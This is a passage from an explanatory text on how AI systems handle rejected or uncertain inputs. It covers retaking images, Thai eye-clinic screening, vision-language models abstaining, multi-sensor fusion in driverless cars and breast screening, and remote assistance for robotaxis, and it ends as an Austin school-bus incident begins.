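Staying put isn't always right either. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and stranded cars can block traffic. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred pulling over because it had been heavily criticized for such blockages, which driverless cars also caused during a later blackout in San Francisco. The choice depends on what the system can't determine. If it can't identify something ahead, braking is usually the best choice. If the car has just hit something and the system can't tell where it went, any movement could make an injury worse, while waiting another ten seconds in a city street usually does little harm.

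### Another frame or a new photograph

Once the holding action has started, the easiest way to resolve the input is to look again, which a video camera already does many times a second. This works well when the problem is brief, such as a passing shadow or a shaking hand, but glare from a low sun will spoil the next thirty frames as well. Waiting a little, or looking from a slightly different position, is better than taking more frames immediately.

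The system also has to combine its successive observations. Uber's car observed the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds but gained little because it kept discarding its earlier measurements.

Repeated attempts also give unfamiliar inputs more chances to pass. In the invented example from the first section, the system wrongly accepted 30 of 100 unfamiliar images. If it photographed the 70 rejected objects again, and the scores varied at random from one photograph to the next, it would accept another 21. A third attempt would bring the total to about 66. Real scores for the same object tend to be similar, so the increase would normally be smaller, but a system that keeps trying until a photograph passes is still less strict than one that applies the same threshold to a single photograph. It is safer to limit the number of attempts and judge all the photographs together.

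### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Retaking a photograph is a greater burden when a patient has to sit for it. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*.

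In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. It could reject a picture for slight blur or a dark area even when it could have made a confident prediction. Good retinal photographs need wide pupils and therefore a dark room, but few of the clinics could darken a room properly. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, often in the same poor lighting.

If a picture was still unusable, the study's rules required a referral to an eye specialist. The patient usually had to travel to another clinic on another day and miss work. Some of these trips were probably unnecessary, since the system had rejected the pictures for poor quality, not because it had found disease. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses felt able to judge whether the disease was present, although their skill varied.

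The share of patients affected was probably higher than 21%. With one photograph per eye, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected picture if the two eyes failed independently. But a dark room or small pupils affect both eyes, so the true figure should lie between 21% and 38%.

Google then changed the rules so that eye specialists looked at the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel (*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This works because a photograph that is too poor for the software may be good enough for a specialist.

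The clinics could also have used eye drops to widen the small pupils. *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008), which describes an earlier Thai project, warns that up to 30% of photographs taken through undilated pupils may be unreadable. The project's staff therefore gave every patient a drop of tropicamide to dilate the pupils before taking any pictures. The drops can cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure in a few people, so staff had to watch for it.

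A later trial at nine Thai clinics, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, gave patients immediate results and referral advice, but excluded anyone whose eyes staff couldn't photograph at all. That is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but the accuracy figures don't cover those patients, and a screening programme has to do something for them. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, counts it as an advantage that software is more objective than people in judging which pictures are unusable. That is useful for comparing clinics, but the software's standard could still be too strict.

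### When to ask the user for better input

Some systems use a hint from a person as well as the picture. In one example, someone clicks on the front right tyre of a photographed car to help the software work out the camera's angle. When the result looks doubtful, the system can ask for another click, but this helps only if the first click caused the problem.

Lemmer and Corso (2020), in *Ground-truth or DAER*, trained a model to predict when a better hint would help. They define the additional error of a hint as

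max(error with this hint − error with the correct hint, 0).

For some pictures, a click adds no error wherever the person places it, because the software ignores it and relies on the picture alone. Asking for another click would then waste the person's time. For other pictures, a click very close to the right spot adds more error than one much further away, so distance from the right spot is a poor guide to which clicks need replacing.

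Their method estimates the probability that a hint is harmful and multiplies it by the additional error expected from a harmful hint. They tested it on 6,042 clicks from online workers. Averaged over all possible coverages, the additional error among accepted clicks was 0.29 with their method, 0.31 with the best alternative and 0.93 when they rejected clicks that led to a low top score. A low score can mean that the picture is hard, in which case a new click won't help. Across their experiments, the method reduced the number of hints that someone had to review for a given accuracy by over 23% compared with strong alternatives.

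An app should ask for a third picture of a leaf only if it has some reason to think the picture will differ from the second. A prompt such as "move closer" or "turn on the flash" gives the user something to change, while a user told only to "try again" will often take the same picture.

### A larger model as a second opinion

A system can also send the rejected picture to a larger model. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and output text, are a natural choice because they can recognise far more than a fixed list of classes. Almost any current one could name the keyboard that PlantVillage's app mistook for a damaged crop. This may be the best inexpensive option when the larger model was trained on that kind of input and the small one wasn't.

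This depends on whether the large model abstains when it is uncertain. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) gave several models from 2024 and early 2025 pictures covered in random noise and asked them to choose from ten classes. Smaller models labelled a noisy cat "dog", "person" or "automobile", while larger ones tended to answer that none of the classes applied. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt allowing the answer "unknown", every model shown in their example gave that answer for the cat. Across 1,000 noisy pictures, the added sentence made the models' answers much more accurate on the pictures they didn't reject, and the models rejected more pictures as the noise increased.

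The wording made a similar difference when the researchers showed a small model a random line drawing and asked it whether this heart trace was normal. The model described a regular heartbeat and answered "normal". When told it could reject anything that didn't look like a heart trace, it answered "unknown".

Permission was not enough for specialist pictures. When Wang and Nalisnick tested models on photographs of galaxies in which human annotators disagreed about whether there were spiral arms, the models failed to recognise the ambiguity. They suggest asking the model for several descriptions of the same picture, a test that needs no labelled data. Descriptions of ordinary photographs vary more when the picture is unclear, but descriptions of an ambiguous galaxy stayed much the same, a sign that the model may lack the knowledge to detect the ambiguity. Current models are several generations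 newer and should do better on many of these pictures, but a designer still needs to test the chosen model on pictures from the actual job.

A system can also check its answer against labelled pictures. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference*, Hariharan, Xu and Yan (2026) compared each new picture with about 130,000 labelled ones. Their system answers normally if the closest matches are similar enough and agree on a class, adds a caution if the evidence is weaker, and otherwise declines. Accuracy rose from 85.84% on all 5,000 test pictures to 88.88% on the 89.04% that the system answered. These percentages imply that it declined about 548 pictures and would have labelled about 335 of them correctly, so roughly three in five rejections were false. All the test pictures came from the 100 classes the system knew, so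 the test did not measure how it handles unfamiliar objects.

A larger model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a second opinion, because it will receive only the difficult pictures. For example, a model that is right on 95% of 1,000 pictures could be right on 99% of the 850 that the first model accepted but only 72% of the 150 that it rejected. The same problem arose with the waste plant's reviewer.

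The second model is most likely to repeat the first one's error when both lack the same information. If glare has hidden the feature that separates two diseases, a larger model can't recover it from that picture. Two models may also share a mistake because they were trained on the same mislabelled photographs, or because both have to choose from the same incomplete list of labels. Telling the second model the first one's answer may bias it towards the same label, so it is better to leave that answer out and to allow "unknown" as a response.

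The designer can run both models on rejected pictures whose true labels are known and count how often the models give the same wrong answer. If this happens often, agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right, and the system shouldn't release a rejected input just because the second model agrees with the first.

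## Passing the input to another sensor

If the answer depends on something a camera doesn't record, such as how far away a dark shape is or what is inside a closed toy, a second photograph or a larger model won't help. The system needs another modality, meaning a different kind of sensing.

### What other sensors measure

An ordinary camera records light, and software finds an object by its contrast with the background. Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that a grey animal on a grey road at night gives the camera little light or contrast. The sensors below depend less on visible light and contrast, or measure something else.

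| Sensor | What it measures | A question it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from the return time of laser pulses | Is the dark patch on the road a stain or an object? | What the object is |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | Is something approaching through the fog? | Fine shape; cloth and wood reflect weakly |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from warm surfaces | Is the shape in the grass an animal or a log? | Anything as warm as its background |
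| Depth camera | Distance at each pixel, usually over a few metres | Is this a face or a photograph of a face? | Identity; glass and sunlight cause errors |
| X-ray | How much radiation a material absorbs | Is there a battery inside the toy? | Materials that absorb about equally |

Waymo's robotaxis combine lidar and radar with cameras. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Radar can measure speed from a single echo, while a camera needs at least two frames. However, radar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, so it gives much less information about a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

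Even if lidar can't identify an object in the road, the distance and shape it measures are often enough, because a car has to avoid a mattress and a fallen sign alike. They aren't enough to predict where the object will go next, because that depends partly on what it is. Lidar or radar may also detect something harmless, such as a cloud of steam or a metal plate lying flat on the road. The measurements also help only if the software uses them. Uber's car in Tempe had lidar and radar, but its software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

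An extra sensor helps with ambiguous inputs only if the classes differ in what it measures. Lidar would be useless for telling two leaf diseases apart, because the diseased leaves have much the same shape.

### Three designs

In constant fusion, every sensor runs all the time. The software converts the measurements to a common clock and coordinate system, combines them into one list of objects, and only then decides whether any object is still too uncertain to classify. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports that Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before fusing them.

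In on-demand sensing, such as the waste plant's X-ray, the camera's classifier runs first. If it rejects the input, the system switches on a second sensor or orders a test, finds the same object in the new measurement, and classifies the object again using both measurements.

Cross-checking is a way to find a broken or blinded sensor. The software uses all the sensors together to estimate what each one should be reading, then compares that with the actual reading. If one sensor is far off, the software drops it and uses the others. This is easier with three sensors than with two, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong.

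On-demand sensing never checks the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier accepts by mistake. With constant fusion, lidar could detect an object even when the camera's software had classified the road as empty with high confidence.

### Price, delay, energy and alignment

Constant fusion is expensive because every vehicle or machine needs the full set of sensors. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, though it said the system cost much less than the previous one. On-demand sensing lets many users share one expensive machine, such as a hospital's MRI scanner, but they have to wait for it.

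Using another sensor can involve a delay of anywhere from milliseconds to months. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) describes a chip that lets the car make decisions within milliseconds from raw camera, lidar and radar data. In a Swedish trial of breast MRI, the scan took 12 minutes, but participants could wait up to three months for it.

Waymo's computer also has to fit in the trunk and run off the car's battery. Energy matters even more for small devices. A 2-watt thermal camera at a wildlife station would use 48 watt-hours a day if it ran continuously, but about 0.6 watt-hours if the station switched it on for ten seconds after each of 100 rejected pictures. However, the animal may have left by the time the thermal camera is ready.

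The system must also match the two measurements to the same object. If a lidar's mounting is off by half a degree, its points land about half a metre to one side at a distance of 60 metres, which is enough to place a pedestrian's outline on empty road. A camera frame and a lidar scan might also be 50 milliseconds apart, in which time a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 75 centimetres. The software can correct for the car's own movement if the sensors' clocks agree, but it has to estimate how far other road users moved.

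### Finding and dropping a faulty sensor

In *Detect, Reject, Correct*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) built an early example of cross-checking for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a square peg 1.4 centimetres wide into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The arm used a colour camera, a depth camera, a force sensor on the wrist, and readings of its own position and speed.

A neural network turns each reading into an estimate with a variance and combines the estimates into one description of the scene. Estimates with a smaller variance count for more. As a simplified example, suppose the depth and force sensors both put the hole 10 centimetres away with a variance of 1, while a spoiled colour image puts it 20 centimetres away with a variance of 0.25. Weighting each estimate by 1/variance gives weights of 1, 1 and 4, so the combined estimate is (10 + 10 + 80)/6, or about 16.7 centimetres.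 The spoiled image outweighs both good sensors because the network gave its estimate a smaller variance.

To find the faulty sensor, the network reconstructs each reading from the combined description. It was trained to do this on clean data, so spoiled readings tend to have a large reconstruction error (the distance between a reading and its reconstruction). The system flags any sensor whose error is above a threshold. One spoiled reading can also distort the other reconstructions, so if the system flags several sensors, it drops only the one whose error is the most standard deviations above its usual level. It then recomputes the description without that sensor.

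The arm's controller was trained on descriptions based on all the sensors, so it could perform worse when a description lacked one. Lee and colleagues therefore removed a random sensor at each training step and penalised the network for the squared distance between the descriptions with and without that sensor.

They tested the result by rotating the images, covering parts of them, changing the lighting, and adding noise to the force readings or setting them to zero. Each percentage below comes from 150 attempts.

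| Spoiled sensor | Success if the system drops it | Success if the system keeps using it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 80.7% | 29.3% |
| Depth camera | 82.0% | 0.7% |
| Force sensor | 78.0% | 81.3% |

When no sensor was spoiled, the arm succeeded 96.7% of the time. Dropping the force sensor made no clear difference, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the controller made little use of it. The force sensor was still a useful backup, since a version trained without force readings succeeded only 44.7% of the time when it had to drop the depth camera.

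A rival model was almost as good at detecting spoiled images, but its success rate fell from 50.0% when it kept using the spoiled images to 8.7% when it dropped the colour camera. Its description of the scene changed too much when a sensor was missing. Dropping a faulty sensor is therefore a good idea only if the designers have trained and tested the rest of the system without it.

The experiment had only one faulty sensor at a time, and the arm's readings of its own position were always reliable. The method also assumes that a strange reading means a faulty sensor. Images of a peg with an unfamiliar shape might be as hard to reconstruct as a faulty sensor's readings, and the system could then drop a working camera. If several sensors give strange readings of the same object, the cause is more likely to be the object than the sensors.

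*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys other ways to manage without a sensor. When extreme temperature swings on Mars broke the inclinometer on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, engineers sent a software patch that changed how its navigation started up. Some methods fill the gap with zeros or with data from a similar example, others generate the missing reading from the remaining sensors, and some networks accept any number of sensors. Generating a reading can keep a network running, but a depth map generated from a colour photograph contains no new measurement of the scene, so the system shouldn't treat it as independent evidence.

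### Choosing which sensor to use next

If each measurement takes time or money, the system has to decide which one to take next and when to stop. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) studies this problem for medical tests. Each test k has a cost c_k, and some information, such as the patient's demographics, is free. A policy picks one test at a time, using the results so far, until it has spent a budget B. The diagnostic model is trained once, with random tests hidden, and then kept fixed, so that any difference in accuracy between policies comes from their choice of tests.

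A policy can also stop before its budget runs out. In *Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion* (2026), acquisition ends when no remaining modality has a positive score or when none is left to measure. The policy also can't choose a modality that is unavailable, for example because the scanner is broken or fully booked.

Suppose a security camera rejects a dark shape that has a 30% chance of being an intruder. Sending a guard unnecessarily costs $20, and missing an intruder costs $100. Without more information, the best choice is to send the guard, at an expected cost of 0.7 × $20 = $14. A thermal image costs $1 and shows a warm shape for 95% of intruders and 10% of everything else. If the operator sends the guard only when the shape is warm, the expected cost is $3.90: $1 for the image, $1.50 for missed intruders and $1.40 for wasted trips.

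The thermal result now determines whether a radar reading could be worth another $3. After a cold reading, the remaining expected loss is $2.33, so even a perfect radar reading would save less than $3. After a warm reading, the remaining expected loss is $3.94, so a very good radar could barely cover its cost.

The operator in this example knows how informative the thermal camera is, but a real policy has to predict that for each input. *Measure Less, Know More* (2026) notes that the ideal choice would require knowing the result of each measurement before taking it. Its policy aims to bring the system's partial description of the input as close as possible to the one that all the measurements would give.

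Sometimes collecting more training data helps more than adding a sensor. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty to guide the choice between collecting more modalities and collecting more examples. The two kinds roughly correspond to ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. All these policies learn from past inputs how useful each measurement is, so their choices are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs.

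### Extra scans after a negative mammogram

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on using another sensor when it is needed. Dense breast tissue and small tumours both look white on a mammogram, which is an X-ray image, as the University of Cambridge explains. In one large screening group from Cambridge, mammography detected only 51.3% of cancers in women with the densest breasts, according to *Acceptance, experience, and feedback for supplemental screening in dense breasts*. A repeat X-ray would probably miss the same tumours.

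Radiologists have already accepted a negative mammogram as normal, so it is not strictly a rejected input. The trials described here added a kind of reject option afterwards by picking out negative results that were less trustworthy than the rest.

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, an AI tool selected women for supplemental MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which averages three scores: the woman's underlying risk of cancer, how likely the tissue is to hide a tumour, and any suspicious signs in the image. It scored mammograms from 59,354 women, and 4,103 of them were eligible because they had a negative mammogram and a very high score. The researchers invited 3,821 of these women, and 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 participants to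 MRI, and 559 had the scan.

MRI found cancer in 36 of these women, or 64 per 1,000. Radiologists flagged 95 scans. Doctors took biopsies from 71 women and found no cancer in 35 of them. In the other 24 cases they couldn't locate the spot again with ultrasound, and most of these women were due for follow-up scans. This is an example of the alignment problem, since the breast has a different shape and position in each examination.

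Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so finding one cancer takes about 200 mammograms. The trial needed about 15.5 MRI scans per cancer, which cost as much as 155 mammograms. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, selected women by breast density alone and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. At that rate, the scans needed to find one cancer cost as much as about 606 mammograms. These figures exclude the cost of biopsies and follow-up.

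The comparison with DENSE is between trials in different countries, and this interim report doesn't compare the MRI group with the control group. The tool's developers also helped run the trial. Some of the original mammograms showed subtle signs of cancer in hindsight, so having radiologists reread the high-scoring images might have found some of these cancers more cheaply. Salim and colleagues planned to test that.

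The British BRAID trial compared extra scans for women aged 50 to 70 with dense breasts and a negative mammogram. The trial, reported by Gilbert, Payne and colleagues in *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (2025), randomly assigned 9,361 women at ten sites to a shortened MRI, an automated ultrasound, a contrast-enhanced mammogram or no extra scan. A contrast-enhanced mammogram is an X-ray taken after an injection of iodine dye, which makes blood vessels easier to see.

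The table combines their detection rates with the recall rates reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Some of the women in ScreenTrustMRI who had no confirmed cancer were still waiting for follow-up.

| Scan | Women scanned | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled with no cancer confirmed, per 1,000 | Such recalls per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustMRI: MRI | 559 | 64 | 106 | 1.6 |
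| BRAID: shortened MRI | 2,130 | 17 | 80 | 4.6 |
| BRAID: contrast-enhanced mammogram | 2,035 | 19 | 78 | 4.1 |
| BRAID: ultrasound | 2,141 | 4 | 36 | 8.5 |

Ultrasound caused the fewest false alarms overall but the most per cancer found. It uses completely different physics from a mammogram, while the contrast-enhanced mammogram is still an X-ray and did about as well as MRI. The new measurement has to show the feature that was hidden, and a dye can do that without a new kind of machine. However, the dye caused 24 reactions in BRAID, one of them severe.

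These figures measure cancers found, not lives saved. BRAID doesn't estimate overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. DENSE comes closer to showing a benefit. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that 2.5 per 1,000 women invited to MRI developed a cancer between screening rounds, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 in the control group. In the second round, MRI found only 5.8 cancers per 1,000 scans, because the first round had already found many cancers. A programme that bases its budget on the first round will therefore underestimate the cost per cancer found in later rounds.

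### When two sensors miss the same object

Suppose a camera misses 5% of obstacles and radar misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of obstacles. But if radar misses 40% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. As with the waste plant's two checks, testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal this overlap.

Weather can cause some of this overlap. Suppose 5% of obstacles appear in heavy rain, where the camera misses 60% and radar misses 29%. In clear weather, the camera misses 2.1% and radar misses 9%. The overall miss rates are still about 5% and 10%. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, they both miss the same obstacle about 1% of the time, twice the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. A shared power supply, dirty window or mislabelled training set can also make sensors fail together.

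To measure the overlap, the designer needs many obstacles that the camera missed. At a 5% miss rate, it takes about 2,000 obstacles to get 100 camera misses. If radar fails on 40 of those, the true share is plausibly between 30% and 50%, which puts the joint miss rate between about 1.5% and 2.5%. Even the upper figure is half the camera's miss rate, so the radar is useful, though less than its specifications suggest.

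### When sensors disagree

A second sensor can also make the system worse if the rule for combining the two sensors' outputs is too simple. Suppose that, as before, the camera misses 5% of obstacles and the radar independently misses 10%. Suppose also that the camera raises false alarms on 1% of clear stretches of road and the radar on 2%.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
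| Use only the camera | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 0.5% | 3% |
| Brake only if both detect something | 14.5% | 0.02% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly triples the misses, and braking for either one triples the false alarms. A better rule takes the conditions into account. Suppose 1% of road stretches contain an obstacle. If the radar detects something and the camera doesn't, Bayes' rule gives a 2% chance of an obstacle in clear weather. In fog, where the camera might miss 60% of obstacles, the chance is 22% if the radar works as well as in clear weather. The car could slow slightly in the first case and brake firmly in the second.

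Adding a sensor can't make a system perform worse on average if the system weighs the evidence correctly, since it could ignore the new sensor. But the software may have the wrong estimate of each sensor's reliability, and this risk is part of the argument over driverless cars.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras, according to Just Auto. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that lidar and radar make driving less safe because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Teslarati reports that Musk was replying to Uber's chief executive, who favours using cameras, lidar and radar together, and said safety improved after Tesla turned its radars off.

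The argument has some merit. The table above shows how a badly chosen rule makes two sensors worse than one, and false alarms can cause sudden braking. A camera-only car is also simpler to build and avoids the problem of aligning cameras with lidar and radar. People drive mainly using their eyes, and Musk has called lidar "expensive and unnecessary", although Waymo says the technology has become much cheaper.

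Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that last point. Carscoops quotes him as saying that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argues that a car with weak sensors stops getting safer well before it is safe enough to drive without anyone behind the wheel. He gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar could identify a pedestrian when the cameras picked up almost nothing.

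Musk also claimed that sensor conflicts were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) has since said that its cars drive fully autonomously on a growing network of freeways, so conflicts between sensors don't rule out highway driving.

Tesla's difficulties in poor visibility support Dolgov's side. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether Tesla's driving software, in about 3.2 million vehicles, fails to detect when its cameras are degraded and to warn the driver. It linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the possible fault. Just Auto adds that in several of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An investigation is not a finding of fault, and nine crashes are weak evidence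 of whether these cars crash more often than similar ones with radar. But a camera-only system especially needs to detect when its cameras are degraded, because it has no other sensor to fall back on.

In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Lambert quotes Musk as saying that the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Limiting the hours is a reasonable precaution and costs less than adding lidar to every car, but the service then doesn't run when the cameras are least reliable.

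Carscoops reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver and Tesla 380,000. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies differ in their maps, software and years of experience too. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the industry standards Waymo wants favour a company with its head start.

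Current evidence favours several sensors for cars that have to drive themselves in darkness, dust or fog. It doesn't rule out a camera-only car being safe enough, particularly in good conditions. A fairer test would compare a well-trained camera-only system with a well-trained system that has all the sensors, using the same recorded drives. Switching off the lidar in a car whose software was built to use it would exaggerate the benefit of lidar, as the comparison with the robot arm's rival model showed.

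## Asking a person while the system waits

When a system asks a person about a rejected input, its holding action has to last until the answer arrives. The most detailed public record of such requests comes from driverless vehicles, largely because of a US Senate inquiry.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their use of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Interiano (2026) replied for the truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Markey's office published that letter with those from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The letters are good evidence of what each design allows a remote person to do, but weaker evidence of how well the design works, because each company was describing itself.

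### A robotaxi request from start to finish

Waymo's letter gives the fullest account of how a car requests help. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may do so even if it could confidently proceed, so some requests are precautions that don't involve a rejected input. Waymo's agents don't monitor the cars for problems, so if a car fails to detect an unknown input, no one is asked about it.

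In a June 2026 recall filed with NHTSA, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of freeway construction zones and made more remote assistance available once a car had entered one. That assistance comes when the car is already somewhere it may not belong. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving across the country, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

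Requests from the car range from simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, to complex problems, such as how to get around an obstacle. Software assigns each request to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type. Agents can use only the tools they are certified for. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and conversations with the police.

The agent then looks at the scene and answers. Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds", including transmission. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the person's response time makes up most of the wait. When many cars send requests at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, the wait can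 be much longer.

Even a few seconds can be too long to wait in a car at full speed. Motional wrote that its cars usually stop or slow to a very low speed before requesting help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, so if nobody replies, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

The car keeps driving or holds its position while it waits. Waymo said the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent answers. The requests that people do answer are therefore probably the harder ones. The software should withdraw a question once the car has resolved it, so that a late answer doesn't change a decision the car has already made.

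When an answer arrives in time, the car checks it against current conditions and can reject it. In Waymo's example, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited for the cyclist to pass before taking it.

Finally, the company logs the exchange. Aurora links each recorded session to the agent's user account, and May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's own log. May Mobility records agents' screens but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them once the session ends. An investigator needs some record of what the agent saw, because the answer alone can't show whether the agent was careless or had a poor picture.

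Agents also help after crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. This order is safer than in the Cruise crash, where the car was already pulling over when remote staff connected. However, Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms the collision. Waymo didn't explain in its letter how the car first makes sure nobody is underneath, which was Koopman's main concern about Cruise.

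### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates, while in remote assistance they only advise the vehicle. Most of the companies said they use only remote assistance. The table combines their letters with the delays that Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What a remote person can do | Direct movement of the vehicle | One-way delay |
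|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short way | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None | Worst case 333 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | None | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
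| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |

Tesla is the clearest exception. Its staff can take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving, if other measures have failed and the car's software grants access. Tesla allows this because a car stuck in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move it.

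The line between advice and control at Waymo is slightly less clear than the title of its *Advice, not control* (2026) suggests. A senior agent can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at fixed steering angles until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The agent doesn't steer continuously, but choosing a steering angle and telling the car to go is closer to driving than answering a question is.

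Delay matters much more for remote driving. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so with that delay the remote driver sees it 1.3 metres behind its true position, and the driver's response takes more time to reach the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for advice.

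The office also criticises Waymo for the longer delay in reaching its overseas agents, but another tenth of a second hardly matters when a stopped car already waits several seconds for an answer. Its concern about driving licences is more serious. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them on local road rules, but an agent who has never driven in Texas may not know from experience when traffic has to stop for a school bus.

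### How often people step in

Markey asked how often vehicles use remote assistance and how often a person's input changes the driving plan. All seven companies withheld the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and argued that the number of requests is a weak indicator of performance because the cars resolve most of them. May Mobility said its rate changes constantly, and that figures from different companies aren't comparable and could be misleading. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Tesla and Aurora said such operational details were proprietary. Motional and Zoox gave neither a figure nor a reason, though Motional described how the mix of its requests had changed.

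May Mobility is right that companies' counts may not be comparable, since one company might count a cabin check as a request and another might not. The companies could solve this by agreeing on categories. The most useful figures would be how many times per 1,000 miles a person's answer changed what the vehicle did, and what share of those answers were wrong.

Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the number of requests per trip. With about 70 agents on duty at any time, the company has 11,760 agent-hours a week for about 400,000 trips, or at most about 106 seconds per trip. If a request took 20 seconds of an agent's time, the average trip could have at most about five. The true number is probably much lower, because agents are sometimes idle and the total includes the team that deals with collisions. Waymo has over 3,000 vehicles, more than 40 for each agent on duty, so the agents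 couldn't be driving the whole fleet remotely. But a limit of five requests per trip is too loose to show whether a typical trip needs any help.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate these practices and is working on legislation to regulate them.

### Austin, 2026: a wrong answer about a school bus

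On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

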